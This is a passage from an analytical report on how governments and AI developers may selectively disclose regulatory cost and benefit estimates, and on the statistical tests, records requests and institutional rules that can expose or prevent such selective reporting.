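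The European Commission has a reasonable argument about the baseline. Member states were late in naming the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on, and the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The Commission argues that such delays could significantly increase compliance costs. They could also have made the duties less effective, so the protection lost through postponement may be smaller than the original assessment of the Act would suggest, though this doesn't justify treating it as zero.

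According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* (2026), the package was presented as technical but proposes substantive changes "without a proper assessment of their potential impact". Calling a change technical is a different justification from calling it urgent. A truly technical correction, such as fixing a wrong cross-reference in the AI Act, leaves an impact assessment few options to compare. But a 16-month delay to the Act's high-risk duties has obvious alternatives, such as a shorter delay or one limited to small firms.

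The Commission consulted widely before proposing the changes. The Council of the European Union presentation lists three public consultations, a call for evidence, a panel of small and medium-sized firms, and meetings called reality checks. These can show what companies find difficult, but they don't by themselves measure the value of the protection lost. The Ombudsman doubted whether reality checks represent all interests fairly, although her inquiry did not cover this package.

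Negotiators agreed on changes to the AI Act on 7 May 2026, ahead of a wider review of the EU's digital laws. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a planned check of the laws' cumulative impact, with a consultation that ran until 11 March 2026. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the changes a rollback of safeguards before they even apply. EDRi campaigned against the changes, so it is worth asking EDRi, too, how much harm the postponed duties would have prevented.

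The Commission's April 2026 plans may make such gaps more common. According to the European Ombudsman, the plans distinguish major initiatives from "targeted" ones, which don't significantly alter a law's objectives and may face different requirements. If the Commission describes the next AI amendment as targeted, it may be able to avoid a full assessment without claiming urgency.

### Comparing drafts and requesting records

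For American rules, the best place to start is the draft the agency sent to OIRA. Executive Order 12866 requires OIRA to release the documents it exchanged with the agency, and requires the agency to identify the changes. A reader can search the draft for dollar amounts and check which ones remain in the published version. This would probably have worked in the tip case, since the drafts contained information that later versions omitted.

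The comparison won't show an estimate that the agency removed before it sent the draft. The agency also doesn't have to identify changes until it publishes the rule, so the documents may arrive too late for people who want to comment on a proposal.

The Freedom of Information Act allows anyone to request federal records, but its fifth exemption protects internal deliberations. An agency can usually withhold documents it wrote to help it reach a decision, including most draft cost estimates. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the exemption can protect a draft even if it contains the agency's last views on a proposal.

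Agencies still have to release facts that they can reasonably separate from the deliberations, and since 2016 they have been allowed to withhold material only if they foresee some harm from releasing it. Requests for specific items, such as the input data, the contractor's final report and the contract, are therefore better than a request for "all documents about costs". If the requester sues, the agency normally has to list what it withheld. An entry for a draft economic analysis would confirm that an estimate existed, even if the court never orders the agency to release it.

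A different exemption protects confidential business information, which may include cost figures that an agency received from AI developers. A request to the agency also can't produce an estimate that a developer never shared with it.

The EU's rules on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, also protect decision-making, but the EU's highest court has limited the Commission's use of that protection. In 2014 the environmental law group ClientEarth requested draft impact assessment documents on environmental inspections and on access to the courts in environmental cases. The Commission refused, arguing that releasing them would undermine its work before it had proposed anything, and a lower court agreed.

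The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in *ClientEarth v Commission* (C-57/16 P) in September 2018. It held that documents written for an impact assessment help form the basis for legislation, so the public should have wide access to them. The Commission can't presume that releasing them would cause harm. It can still refuse to release a particular document if it explains how disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making and no overriding public interest favours release.

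Someone could use this ruling to ask for the calculations behind the €5 billion, or for earlier drafts of the Digital Omnibus staff document. But the ClientEarth case took more than four years, while Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI Act changes within six months of the proposal. The right of access covers only documents that exist, so no one can use it to make the Commission carry out an assessment it skipped.

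### Leaks and court disclosure

Leaks can be much faster than an Inspector General's investigation. The first report on the tip analysis appeared eight weeks after the proposal, whereas the Inspector General's findings took three years. Leaks can also prompt others to ask questions. Penn (2018), in *Labor Dept. Tip-Pooling Response Doesn't Satisfy Top Democrat*, reports that a congressman wrote to the department twice about the missing analysis. The department defended the proposal in its reply, but he complained that the reply did not address the reports of withheld information.

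A leak may give readers only the source's account of an estimate. In the tip case, people who read "billions" in February and "$640 million" in March couldn't compare the assumptions behind the two figures. Anonymous sources may also oppose the policy and mention only the calculations that support their view. Legal protection for whistleblowers reduces the risk of coming forward, but readers still need the document to check the number.

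Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents that no public records law covers. American school districts are suing Meta and other companies over the effects of social media on young people. According to a Reuters report of November 2025, a filing in that case alleges that Meta stopped an internal project, begun in 2020, after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filing also alleges that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

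Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and it accused the plaintiffs of choosing misleading quotations. It also said it had spent more than a decade listening to parents and making real changes to protect teenagers. Its objection to the method is plausible, because participants knew they had given up Facebook, and news coverage might have led them to expect to feel better. The alleged statement to Congress could also be accurate even if the study was sound, because a one-week study of Facebook users does not measure harm to teenage girls. However, the filing alleges that some of Meta's own researchers considered the findings valid.

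The case concerns social media rather than AI safeguards, but it shows how a lawsuit could reveal a developer's internal research and why such evidence needs checking. A plaintiff's lawyers may quote only the messages that help them, while the rest stay sealed. To judge Meta's explanation, a reader would need the study's original plan and the dates of the objections. The explanation is much more believable if Meta's researchers raised the flaw before they saw the results.

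## Statistical tests for selective reporting

Even when drafts and emails are unavailable, the published estimates may show a pattern that honest reporting would rarely produce. Economists look for estimates clustered on the convenient side of a legal threshold, for imprecise studies that lean further in one direction than precise ones, and for cost forecasts that are repeatedly too high or repeatedly too low. These tests need many estimates, so they are better at detecting selective reporting across an agency or a field of research than at judging a single figure.

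### Bunching below a threshold

An agency that wants to avoid a full federal analysis has a reason to keep its estimate just under $100 million a year. Possible tactics for avoiding White House review include understating a rule's impact and splitting a large rule into smaller ones (Mendelson and Wiener 2014). A bunching test counts the estimates on each side of the threshold and compares the counts with what chance would produce.

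Suppose an agency has published 18 cost estimates between $90 million and $110 million, and 14 of them are below $100 million. If an honest estimate in this range is equally likely to fall on either side, the 18 estimates are like 18 tosses of a fair coin. Those tosses have 262,144 possible sequences, of which 4,048 contain 14 or more heads. The chance that at least 14 estimates would fall below $100 million is therefore about 1.5 per cent.

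With only five estimates, the most extreme result is all five falling below the line, which has about a 3 per cent chance (1 in 32). The chance of at least four doing so is 19 per cent, so that result is hardly suspicious. These figures assume the reader decided beforehand to look for estimates below the line. If five estimates above it would have seemed just as suspicious, the 3 per cent doubles to 6. Running the test many times also creates false alarms. If 20 honest agencies each have a 5 per cent chance of failing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will.

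The 1.5 per cent is the probability that an agency that doesn't shade its estimates would still get 14 or more out of 18 below the line. It is easily misread as the probability that the agency is innocent. Suppose one agency in ten shades its estimates, and that shading puts 70 per cent of them below the line. Such an agency has a 33 per cent chance of getting 14 or more out of 18. Among 1,000 agencies, about 33 of the 100 that shade would show the pattern, as would about 14 of the 900 that don't. About three in ten of the agencies showing the pattern would therefore be innocent.

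The even split is itself an assumption, and often a poor one, because cheap rules are more common than expensive ones. If rules at any given cost are four times as common as rules at twice that cost, the result depends heavily on how wide a band the reader counts:

| Estimates counted | Honest estimates expected below $100 million | Chance of 14 or more out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Any band, assuming an even split | 50% | 1.5% |
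| $90 million to $110 million | 55% | 4.1% |
| $50 million to $150 million | 75% | 52% |

In the widest band, an honest agency would put about 14 out of 18 estimates below the threshold. A narrower band is less likely to implicate an honest agency, but it contains fewer rules, and 18 is already a small number. With 18 estimates, an agency that puts 70 per cent of them below the threshold would fail the test at the usual 5 per cent level only about half the time. Catching it four times in five would require roughly 40 estimates close to the threshold.

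Researchers with more data fit a smooth curve to the values further from the threshold and use that, rather than an assumed even split, to predict how many should lie close by. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of whether money launderers keep transactions below the amounts that trigger bank alerts, sets out two conditions for this method. People must move values in only one direction and by a limited amount, and the values must follow a smooth pattern when nobody moves them.

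Round numbers break the second condition. An analyst with only a rough cost estimate may write "$100 million" without thinking about the law, and the test result can depend on whether that figure counts as above or below the threshold. In Colombia, officials estimate the value of a public contract before buying, and different procedures apply above and below certain thresholds. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) found about 49,600 more contracts than expected at or below the threshold for small purchases. A quarter of them were exactly at the threshold, which the law allows. Without these, the excess was still 37,070.

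The Colombian officials might also have shared innocent budgeting habits, such as tying budgets to that year's minimum wage. Allowing for this made the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, about five times larger. The excess was still almost five standard errors from zero, which would very rarely happen by chance. With only a few dozen contracts, the same correction could easily have made the excess indistinguishable from chance.

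A better way to rule out round numbers as the cause of bunching is to look at the same values before the threshold existed. *Higher Bar or Obstacle Course* did this with project sizes in a large British public organisation. After managers introduced a review for projects above a certain size, staff manipulated sizes around the threshold to avoid the review. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation* examined American companies around a $75 million threshold for shares held by outsiders. It found no detectable bunching from 1993 to 2002, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposed heavier duties, and a modest amount from 2003 to 2009. There was almost none from 2010 to 2015, so a result from one period may not hold for another.

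The federal threshold for economically significant rules has also changed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Chapter 8* records that it was $100 million from 1993, rose to $200 million in April 2023 and returned to $100 million in 2025. If agencies understate their estimates to avoid the full analysis, the estimates should have clustered just under $200 million while the higher threshold applied, and just under $100 million before and after. The test would have to use the largest of each rule's costs, benefits and transfers. It would exclude rules without a published dollar figure, and an agency that wants to avoid review might well prefer not to publish one.

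In *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect and “OIRA Avoidance” in the Agencies?*, Acs and Cameron (2017) looked for a related kind of avoidance in actual US rules. They compared 18 executive agencies with seven independent commissions from 1995 to 2010. Presidents could appoint leaders to both, but the White House reviewed only the executive agencies' rules. If review drove agencies to split large rules into small ones, the agencies under the heaviest review should have produced fewer large rules and more small ones. Acs and Cameron found no evidence of this. However, they counted rules rather than examining dollar estimates, so an agency could have lowered a $104 million estimate to $98 million without affecting their results much.

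### Asymmetry in a funnel plot

A funnel plot compares many studies of the same effect, such as the effect of one policy on employment. Each study is a dot, with its result on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Precise studies sit close together at the top, and imprecise ones spread out at the bottom. The dots spread equally to both sides if researchers publish whatever they find, but if researchers drop results on one side, that side is thin at the bottom.

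A regression turns the picture into numbers:

reported result = β₁ + β₀ × standard error + random error

Without selective reporting, a study's standard error shouldn't affect its average result, so β₀ should be near zero. A β₀ far from zero suggests selection, because a small study needs a large effect to look convincing, and researchers may keep changing their method until they find one. As the standard error shrinks to zero, the β₀ term disappears, so β₁ estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. In practice, researchers divide the equation by the standard error so that precise studies count for more.

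In *Publication Selection Bias in Minimum-Wage Research?*, Doucouliagos and Stanley (2008) applied this test to 1,474 estimates from 64 American studies of how minimum wages affect employment. The estimates are elasticities, so −0.1 means that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduces employment by 1 per cent. In 39 studies of teenagers across the country, β₀ was −2.98 and β₁ was −0.017. With these values, the average reported elasticity would be −0.315 for studies with a standard error of 0.10 and −0.077 for more precise studies with a standard error of 0.02.

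| Minimum-wage estimates used | Elasticity | Employment change after a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of all 1,474 | −0.190 | −1.9% |
| Average giving precise estimates more weight | −0.054 | −0.54% |
| Corrected, all 1,474 estimates | −0.009 | −0.09% |
| Corrected, one result from each of the 64 studies | −0.002 | −0.02% |

The correction removes almost the whole effect, and the value in the last row can't be distinguished from zero. But the funnel could also be lopsided without selective reporting. Results in this field became less negative over time, so if older studies also had less data, imprecise studies would show larger job losses. Small studies may also cover industries where the effect really is larger. Doucouliagos and Stanley allowed for the age of the data, the industry, the workers and the statistical method, and still found strong evidence of selection.

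However, the corrected value depended on which methods they treated as best practice, and ranged from −0.009 to +0.065 for 2000. Neumark and Wascher's 2007 review covered most of the same studies without a regression of this kind, and concluded that minimum wages do reduce employment among low-skilled workers.

In an earlier test of minimum-wage studies, Card and Krueger found in 1995 that studies with larger samples didn't produce statistically stronger results, as they should if the effect is real. They took this as a sign of publication selection. Doucouliagos and Stanley point out that the same pattern would appear if the minimum wage had no effect on employment, because larger samples produce statistically stronger results only when there is an effect to detect.

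De Linde Leonard, Stanley and Doucouliagos found no evidence of reporting bias when they applied similar methods to 236 elasticities and 710 results of another kind from British minimum-wage research. The American result is therefore harder to dismiss as a product of the method.

The same regression can be used to correct estimates of the value of a statistical life, which agencies use to price lives saved. Economists often estimate this value from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. A researcher who finds that workers accept less pay for more danger has a reason to leave that result out, because it looks wrong. *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi, 2018) compared all the reported estimates with only the best one from each study. The corrected value was $8.1 million from the full set but $3.5 million from the best estimates. With more reliable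 data on workplace deaths, the two values rose to $11.4 million and $4.4 million.

An opponent of a safety rule could therefore cite $3.5 million as the value corrected for bias, and a supporter could say the same of $11.4 million. Viscusi favours the full set of estimates, because choosing a "best" estimate adds another round of selection. Agencies use roughly $10 million, which is within the range of his results for the full set.

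The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical research, advises against testing a funnel plot with fewer than ten studies. Doucouliagos and Stanley detected selection in 14 of the studies that Card and Krueger had used, but the pattern was extreme. The test also requires a standard error for each estimate, or enough information to calculate one. Doucouliagos and Stanley had to discard 142 estimates that lacked this, and most cost estimates for regulations would have to be discarded for the same reason. An impact assessment may give a low and a high figure, but these usually reflect different assumptions rather than chance variation.

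Even a very asymmetric funnel plot is weak evidence that any one researcher reported selectively. Each researcher may have honestly reported a single study, and journal editors may have preferred studies with striking results.

### Forecasts compared with actual costs

Once a rule is in force, researchers can compare its predicted (ex ante) cost with what firms spent (ex post). *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) made this comparison for 25 American environmental and workplace safety rules. Twelve had cost less than predicted and six had cost more.

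Among the 25 rules, 12 of the 18 misses were overestimates. A forecaster equally likely to miss in either direction would overestimate at least 12 times out of 18 about 12 per cent of the time, so the count alone is not strong evidence of a tendency to overestimate. But it is evidence against the suspicion that agencies routinely understate costs to get their rules approved, which would produce mostly underestimates. In each of ten later surveys of such comparisons, most forecasts were higher than the measured cost. However, the surveys may share some cases, and they can include only rules whose actual costs someone has measured.

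Much of the overestimation came from quantities rather than prices. Harrington and colleagues trace these errors to mistaken baselines and to firms that didn't fully comply. For example, the rule that would make 20 AI developers buy a $2 million audit each has a forecast cost of $40 million a year. If six developers ignore it, the actual cost is $28 million, and the forecast was 43 per cent too high even though the price per audit was right. If the forecast benefit was $120 million and each audit contributed equally, the actual benefit also falls, to $84 million. Supporters who say that regulation usually costs less than predicted should therefore check whether its benefits were also smaller than predicted.

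Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of cost per unit for EPA and workplace safety rules were too high about as often as too low. But they were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. These rules let firms choose how to comply, and firms found cheaper technology that nobody had predicted. Some forecasts were too high because agencies changed the rule after preparing the estimate, or because the law encouraged them to publish a maximum. Agencies may also have corrected low forecasts more often than high ones, since firms that would pay for a rule have more reason to complain about low ones.

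Critics have accused OIRA of cutting benefit estimates and inflating cost estimates to delay rules. The Regulatory Review's *Cost and Benefit Changes During Federal Rulemakings* compared the estimates in proposed and final rules and found no systematic change in that direction. The comparison can't detect changes that OIRA requested before an agency published its proposal, which is when the tip-pooling estimates disappeared.

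Benefit forecasts are also wrong in both directions. According to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, the research institute Resources for the Future reviewed 22 past requirements and found that agencies had overestimated the benefits of ten, underestimated those of six, and been relatively accurate on the other six. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, at least ten of the 16 errors would be overestimates about 23 per cent of the time. The Forum usually argues for lighter regulation, but these counts are weak evidence for or against it.

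Forecasts for large public projects show a much clearer bias than cost forecasts for rules, and in the opposite direction. ENR's *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*, from the construction trade press, reports University of Oxford research on projects spanning 86 years, which found that forecasters consistently overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs. The researchers blamed ingrained optimism. Someone who promotes a new railway wants it approved and often believes in it, and the same could be true of officials who promote an AI rule. But a railway's builder pays its costs directly, whereas a regulator predicts what other organisations will spend, so the record on projects is only a rough guide to rules.

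The way a survey averages its results can also make unbiased forecasts look biased. Suppose one rule is forecast to cost $40 million but costs $20 million, and another is forecast to cost $20 million but costs $40 million. The two errors are equal and opposite, but the ratios of forecast to actual cost are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so forecasts look 25 per cent too high. Comparing total forecast costs with total actual costs avoids the problem in this example, though one very large rule can then dominate the result.

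If an agency's wrong estimates err in one direction twice as often as in the other, a researcher needs roughly 55 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. The measured costs can be slanted too. Firms that want the rule repealed may overstate its cost by including spending they would have made without it, while supporters who count only outside fees will understate it.

### What can be done for AI now

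Official estimates for AI measures are far too few for any of these tests. California's assessment, the UK's 2023 assessment and the European Commission's work on the AI Act concern different laws, count different costs and were written under different thresholds. If five AI rules eventually have both a forecast and a measured cost, all five forecasts would have to miss in the same direction for the result to pass even the one-sided test.

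A researcher could get more estimates by including an agency's other rules. For example, they could look at every estimate California agencies have published near the state's $50 million threshold, whatever the subject. A cluster below the threshold would be a reason to check the next AI estimate more carefully, but it would not show that anyone had deliberately lowered that estimate.

A funnel plot of the developers' own figures may be possible sooner. A refusal rate comes from a sample, so anyone who knows the sample's size can calculate a standard error. For a filter that refuses 0.4 per cent of requests, the standard error is about 0.09 percentage points on 5,000 requests and 0.009 points on 500,000. If small tests regularly reported lower refusal rates than large ones, developers might be publishing their luckiest results or running small tests on easier requests. The plot would need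 at least ten tests of similar filters on similar traffic, and developers seldom publish figures that comparable.

A bunching test might also work on the training compute that developers report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it gives the developer extra duties. A cluster of models reported just below that threshold could mean that developers understated their estimates, or that they trained smaller models to avoid the duties, which would be a real effect of the law rather than selective disclosure. Outside estimates of training compute are probably too rough to distinguish these explanations.

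Comparing forecasts with actual costs is the most promising test for the next few years, but some of the data must be collected before a rule takes effect. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, so researchers can still record what firms do without them. For California's law on frontier models, which is already in force, they would have to reconstruct the baseline from earlier safety frameworks and company records. A useful record of each measure would contain:

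- every cost and benefit forecast, with its date, its author, who paid for it and the version of the law it covers
- the number of firms expected to comply and the predicted cost for each, kept separate
- the range of each estimate, and whether it reflects chance or different assumptions
- what a sample of firms was already doing a year before the duties began
- the number of firms that later complied, the hours they spent and the fees they paid
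- incidents before and after, counted in the same way

Researchers could distinguish weak compliance from cheaper technology if they kept the number of firms separate from the cost per firm. For example, California's forecast for automated decisions includes 5,233 firms. If only 2,000 of them ever give consumers the required notice, total spending will probably fall below the forecast, even if the agency underestimated the cost per firm.

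## Rules that make selective disclosure harder

Leaks, inspectors and hostile consultants exposed many of the omissions described so far, often after officials had made their decision. A rule can force earlier disclosure. But a rule that stops an agency from withholding a study may not stop it from quoting only the discount rate it prefers. It therefore helps to ask which kind of selection each rule prevents and how a publisher could get around it.

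### Independent review

The EU, the UK and the US each have a body that checks impact assessments, with very different powers:

| Body | Members | Can it stop a proposal? | Who can get past it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Scrutiny Board (EU) | Five Commission officials, four outside experts | It can hold one up | After two negative opinions, a Commission vice-president |
| Regulatory Policy Committee (UK) | Independent experts | No | Any minister |
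| OIRA (US) | White House staff | Yes, by returning the rule to the agency | The president and senior White House officials |

According to the European Commission's *What it does*, an EU proposal with an impact assessment needs a positive opinion, with or without reservations, from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. If the Board gives a second negative opinion, only the vice-president for relations with the other EU institutions can put the proposal to the commissioners.

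In its first opinion, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) rejected the draft AI Act assessment because Commission staff had not explained why they discarded some options or shown how large the costs would be for the kinds of AI the law would regulate. The staff rewrote the assessment, and the Board passed it in March 2021 but complained that it still "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels and does not present their sources".

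The Board also asked where and why the costs differed from those in the supporting study. The draft estimated that the main requirements would cost a one-time €6,000 to €7,000 plus €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each application, whereas Renda and colleagues estimated €29,277 a year. There may have been a good reason for the gap, but the Commission did not have to satisfy the Board about it before proposing the Act a month later. The draft's summary table listed four benefits without giving a money value for any of them.

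The Board had more effect on the Cloud and AI Development Act, a plan to expand Europe's computing capacity. In its first opinion, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026) called the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible". In its second, it found that the revised draft still left out transition costs, and that the results seemed to be driven by assumptions the staff admitted were arbitrary. The Board passed the third draft but asked the staff to add the cost of moving to new cloud services to the summary table. The staff had described that cost in a box and an annex, where few readers would look.

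Reviewers can therefore catch missing categories, convenient assumptions and buried figures. They are less likely to catch a withheld study, because they mostly see what the department sends them. According to a note published by the European Ombudsman, the Board is also not meant to have deep knowledge of any one policy area.

The Commission can also reduce the Board's role. Under its April 2026 plans (*A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*), the Board will scrutinise more proposals, but will give recommendations instead of a rated opinion on "targeted" and urgent ones. This adds scrutiny for an AI amendment that the Board would otherwise never have seen, but weakens it for one that would have needed a positive opinion. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, objects that the Board has no power to judge whether a proposal is really urgent.

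The Board does not review later amendments either. According to the European Commission, Parliament no longer assesses its own amendments, and the Council never has. The Commission wants both to estimate the effects of substantial amendments, but all its examples are amendments that add costs, such as by creating reporting duties or extending a law to small firms, so one that removed a protection might not count as substantial.

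The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee has no veto and relies on persuasion. *Why the RPC matters because independent scrutiny improves UK regulation* (2026) reports that the committee first rates more than 30 per cent of assessments unfit for purpose, but less than 5 per cent once departments finish them. The committee also found that early assessments of trade deals stressed the opportunities and gave too little attention to costs and risks. The percentages are the committee's own, and departments may send in rough drafts because they expect comments. Still, the trade cases suggest that persuasion can get a one-sided analysis corrected.

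A "fit for purpose" rating from the Regulatory Policy Committee may cover only part of an assessment. The committee's *The Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) gives that bill's assessment this rating, but the rating covers only the direct cost to business and the analysis of small firms, not the £10 billion overall net benefit, most of which came from digital identity measures. The department compared only its preferred option with doing nothing, although it had also described a smaller option and a larger one. The committee has since shifted its attention to the case for regulating and the choice of options, according to its *RPC publishes its corporate report for 2024 to 2025* (2025).

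Ministers can ignore a bad rating or act before they receive one. In February 2026 the Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) rated the assessments for new energy standards for buildings unfit for purpose, but the government still stated on its page that the standards "will be implemented". Gibson (2025), who chairs the committee, wrote that bills continued to reach Parliament without an opinion that should have been available. The committee publishes a statement when this happens.

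OIRA has the strongest formal power, but it is part of the administration whose rules it reviews. In the tip-pooling case, the White House budget director reportedly overruled OIRA's head. Independence also isn't enough if nobody redoes the calculations, as the California Department of Finance's letter showed.

### Fixing the method in advance

Reviewers usually see an assessment after the analysts have seen their results. Registration requires the analysts to commit to a method before they see any results. Before commissioning any work, an agency would publish its baseline, its discount rates, the studies it planned to buy and how it would combine conflicting results.

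If the agency in the audit example has registered both studies of the benefits, it can't quietly drop one, because readers know to ask for it. Registration also limits the advantage of making many estimates, since a developer that has to name a single method beforehand can't try ten methods and publish the highest estimate.

Antidepressant trials show why such rules are worth trying. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 trials in the US drug regulator's files with what appeared in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective.

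Trial registration may have changed what researchers report. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials on heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, including the standard care that new treatments were compared with, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

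Failures in clinical trial reporting show that registration needs someone to compare the plan with the report, and a penalty for breaking the rules. American law requires many clinical trials to report results within a year of finishing. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that only 41 per cent of 4,209 trials had done so on time, and that the regulator had not fined anyone. *COMPare* (Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in leading journals against their registered plans and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

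The plan also has to be specific. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur et al., 2024) found that registering an economics experiment reduced selective reporting only when the registration included a detailed analysis plan.

Registration is easier to game for impact assessments than for clinical trials, which have to recruit patients before they have any data. An economist working with existing data can try many methods and then register the one that gives the result they want. Registration is therefore most useful for data that don't exist yet, such as a developer's refusal rate on next month's traffic or firms' spending once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. For forecasts from existing data, a standard method chosen by someone other than the agency is a better safeguard.

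### Ranges, alternatives and working models

A rule that requires ranges would make the agency in the audit example publish all four results, from a loss of $60 million to a gain of $80 million, with the assumptions behind each. This directly addresses the problem of agencies choosing which estimates to publish, provided the agency discloses every estimate it has.

An agency can evade the rule by publishing a range too wide to be useful, or by comparing its plan with alternatives nobody would choose. A better rule would also require a central estimate with reasons, and at least one alternative slightly weaker than the plan and one slightly stronger. All the estimates should use the same baseline, years and version of the regulation, which would have prevented the problem in California's final table of privacy options.

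Publishing the model and data lets outsiders test an estimate instead of arguing about its author's motives. Genest and Williams could find the growth-rate error in California's assessment because Behnke and colleagues had printed the formula. In a famous case in economics, researchers reported that the economies of countries with public debt above 90 per cent of GDP shrank by an average of 0.1 per cent a year. For *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2014), Herndon, Ash and Pollin obtained the researchers' spreadsheet and found that a formula skipped five countries. After they corrected the formula, restored missing data and changed the weighting, average growth was 2.2 per cent.

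But publication shows only the released version, not the other nineteen runs. A consultant may also refuse to share a model it owns. An agency can use the contract to require a log of every run and a copy of the model that outsiders can use. Firms' confidential data is harder to handle, but the agency can publish ranges or give an outside reviewer access.

### Compulsory review after a law takes effect

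An ex post review measures actual costs and benefits, so it can expose a slanted forecast even if no drafts survive. It may also discourage slanting, if officials expect their forecasts to be checked.

In the UK, the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 requires many regulations affecting business to include a review clause, usually with a five-year deadline. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* tracks these clauses in secondary legislation, the detailed rules ministers make under an Act. An AI Act passed by Parliament would need its own review clause.

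Departments often miss the deadline for post-implementation reviews. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) reports that overdue reviews fell from more than 80 in April 2025 to 47 that December, after the committee began publishing each department's record. The total was still 47 in May 2026, when the department then responsible for science and technology had four overdue and had missed its own April target. *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the total was 40 by November. The housing department had promised to clear its backlog of six reviews by that month but still had six.

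Publicity helped, but it didn't replace a penalty. One possible penalty is a sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Supporters of the law then have a reason to finish the review, but opponents have a reason to obstruct it. A safer design would have someone other than the sponsoring department do the review, with money set aside when the law passes. Five years is also a long time in AI, so a check on costs after 18 months would be worthwhile.

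### Rules that apply to AI developers

The new AI laws and promises mostly address risk. California's SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own safety framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

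This ban would normally not cover a false claim that a filter adds 1 per cent to running costs. It might cover a claim that a developer uses a fifth of its computing to prevent catastrophes, because that describes how the company manages the risk. The word "misleading" could also matter, since a developer can mislead with accurate figures.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have similar limits. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if those employees have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. The protections could cover a safety researcher who reports a hidden test result, but probably not a finance analyst who reports a hidden cost estimate, though other laws might protect the analyst.

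Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, but the auditor's instructions determine what an audit can reveal about cost. An auditor hired to check whether a developer follows its safety framework has no reason to examine the budget unless the framework promises a certain level of spending. An auditor told to check every figure in a developer's public safety reports would also have to trace any cost figures in them. The developer could still avoid that check by putting its cost figures in a press release instead.

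In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. An evaluator inside a company could learn what the company's safeguards cost and which estimates it never published. What the public learns would depend on whether evaluators can see budgets, publish without the company's approval, and keep their posts after an unwelcome report.

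Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Its terms include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these three terms requires the companies to publish costs. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that broke it would mainly risk embarrassment.

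Securities law covers costs more directly. A company selling shares to the American public must describe the material effects that complying with government regulation may have on its spending, earnings and competitive position. It can be liable if its registration statement omits a material fact that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main securities anti-fraud rule's ban on misleading statements covers statements that mislead by omission but not pure silence, even when another rule requires disclosure. In *Omnicare* (2015), it held that even an honest opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. Investors could therefore have a strong case against a developer that told them it expected an AI law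 to have little effect on its earnings while holding an internal estimate that the law would cut earnings by a quarter.

Most compliance costs are too small for securities disclosure rules to matter, because few investors would care about them. A hypothetical $5 million compliance bill would be 0.04 per cent of what Anthropic spent on operations in 2025. Securities law also generally doesn't cover a letter to a state senator, unless investors are likely to rely on it. These rules therefore discourage a developer from understating large costs to investors more than they discourage it from overstating small costs to legislators.

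### Objections and replies

Governments most often object that these rules cause delay. The UK Cabinet Office's *Ministers rip up consultation culture* reports that a pilot found 131 consultation requirements in ten pieces of legislation. In *UK govt considers axing regulatory watchdog; signals no final decision*, Figueiredo (2026) reported that officials were reviewing whether the Regulatory Policy Committee had slowed reforms. Almost five months passed between the first and third submissions of the Cloud and AI Development Act. Delaying an urgent safety measure leaves people without its protection.

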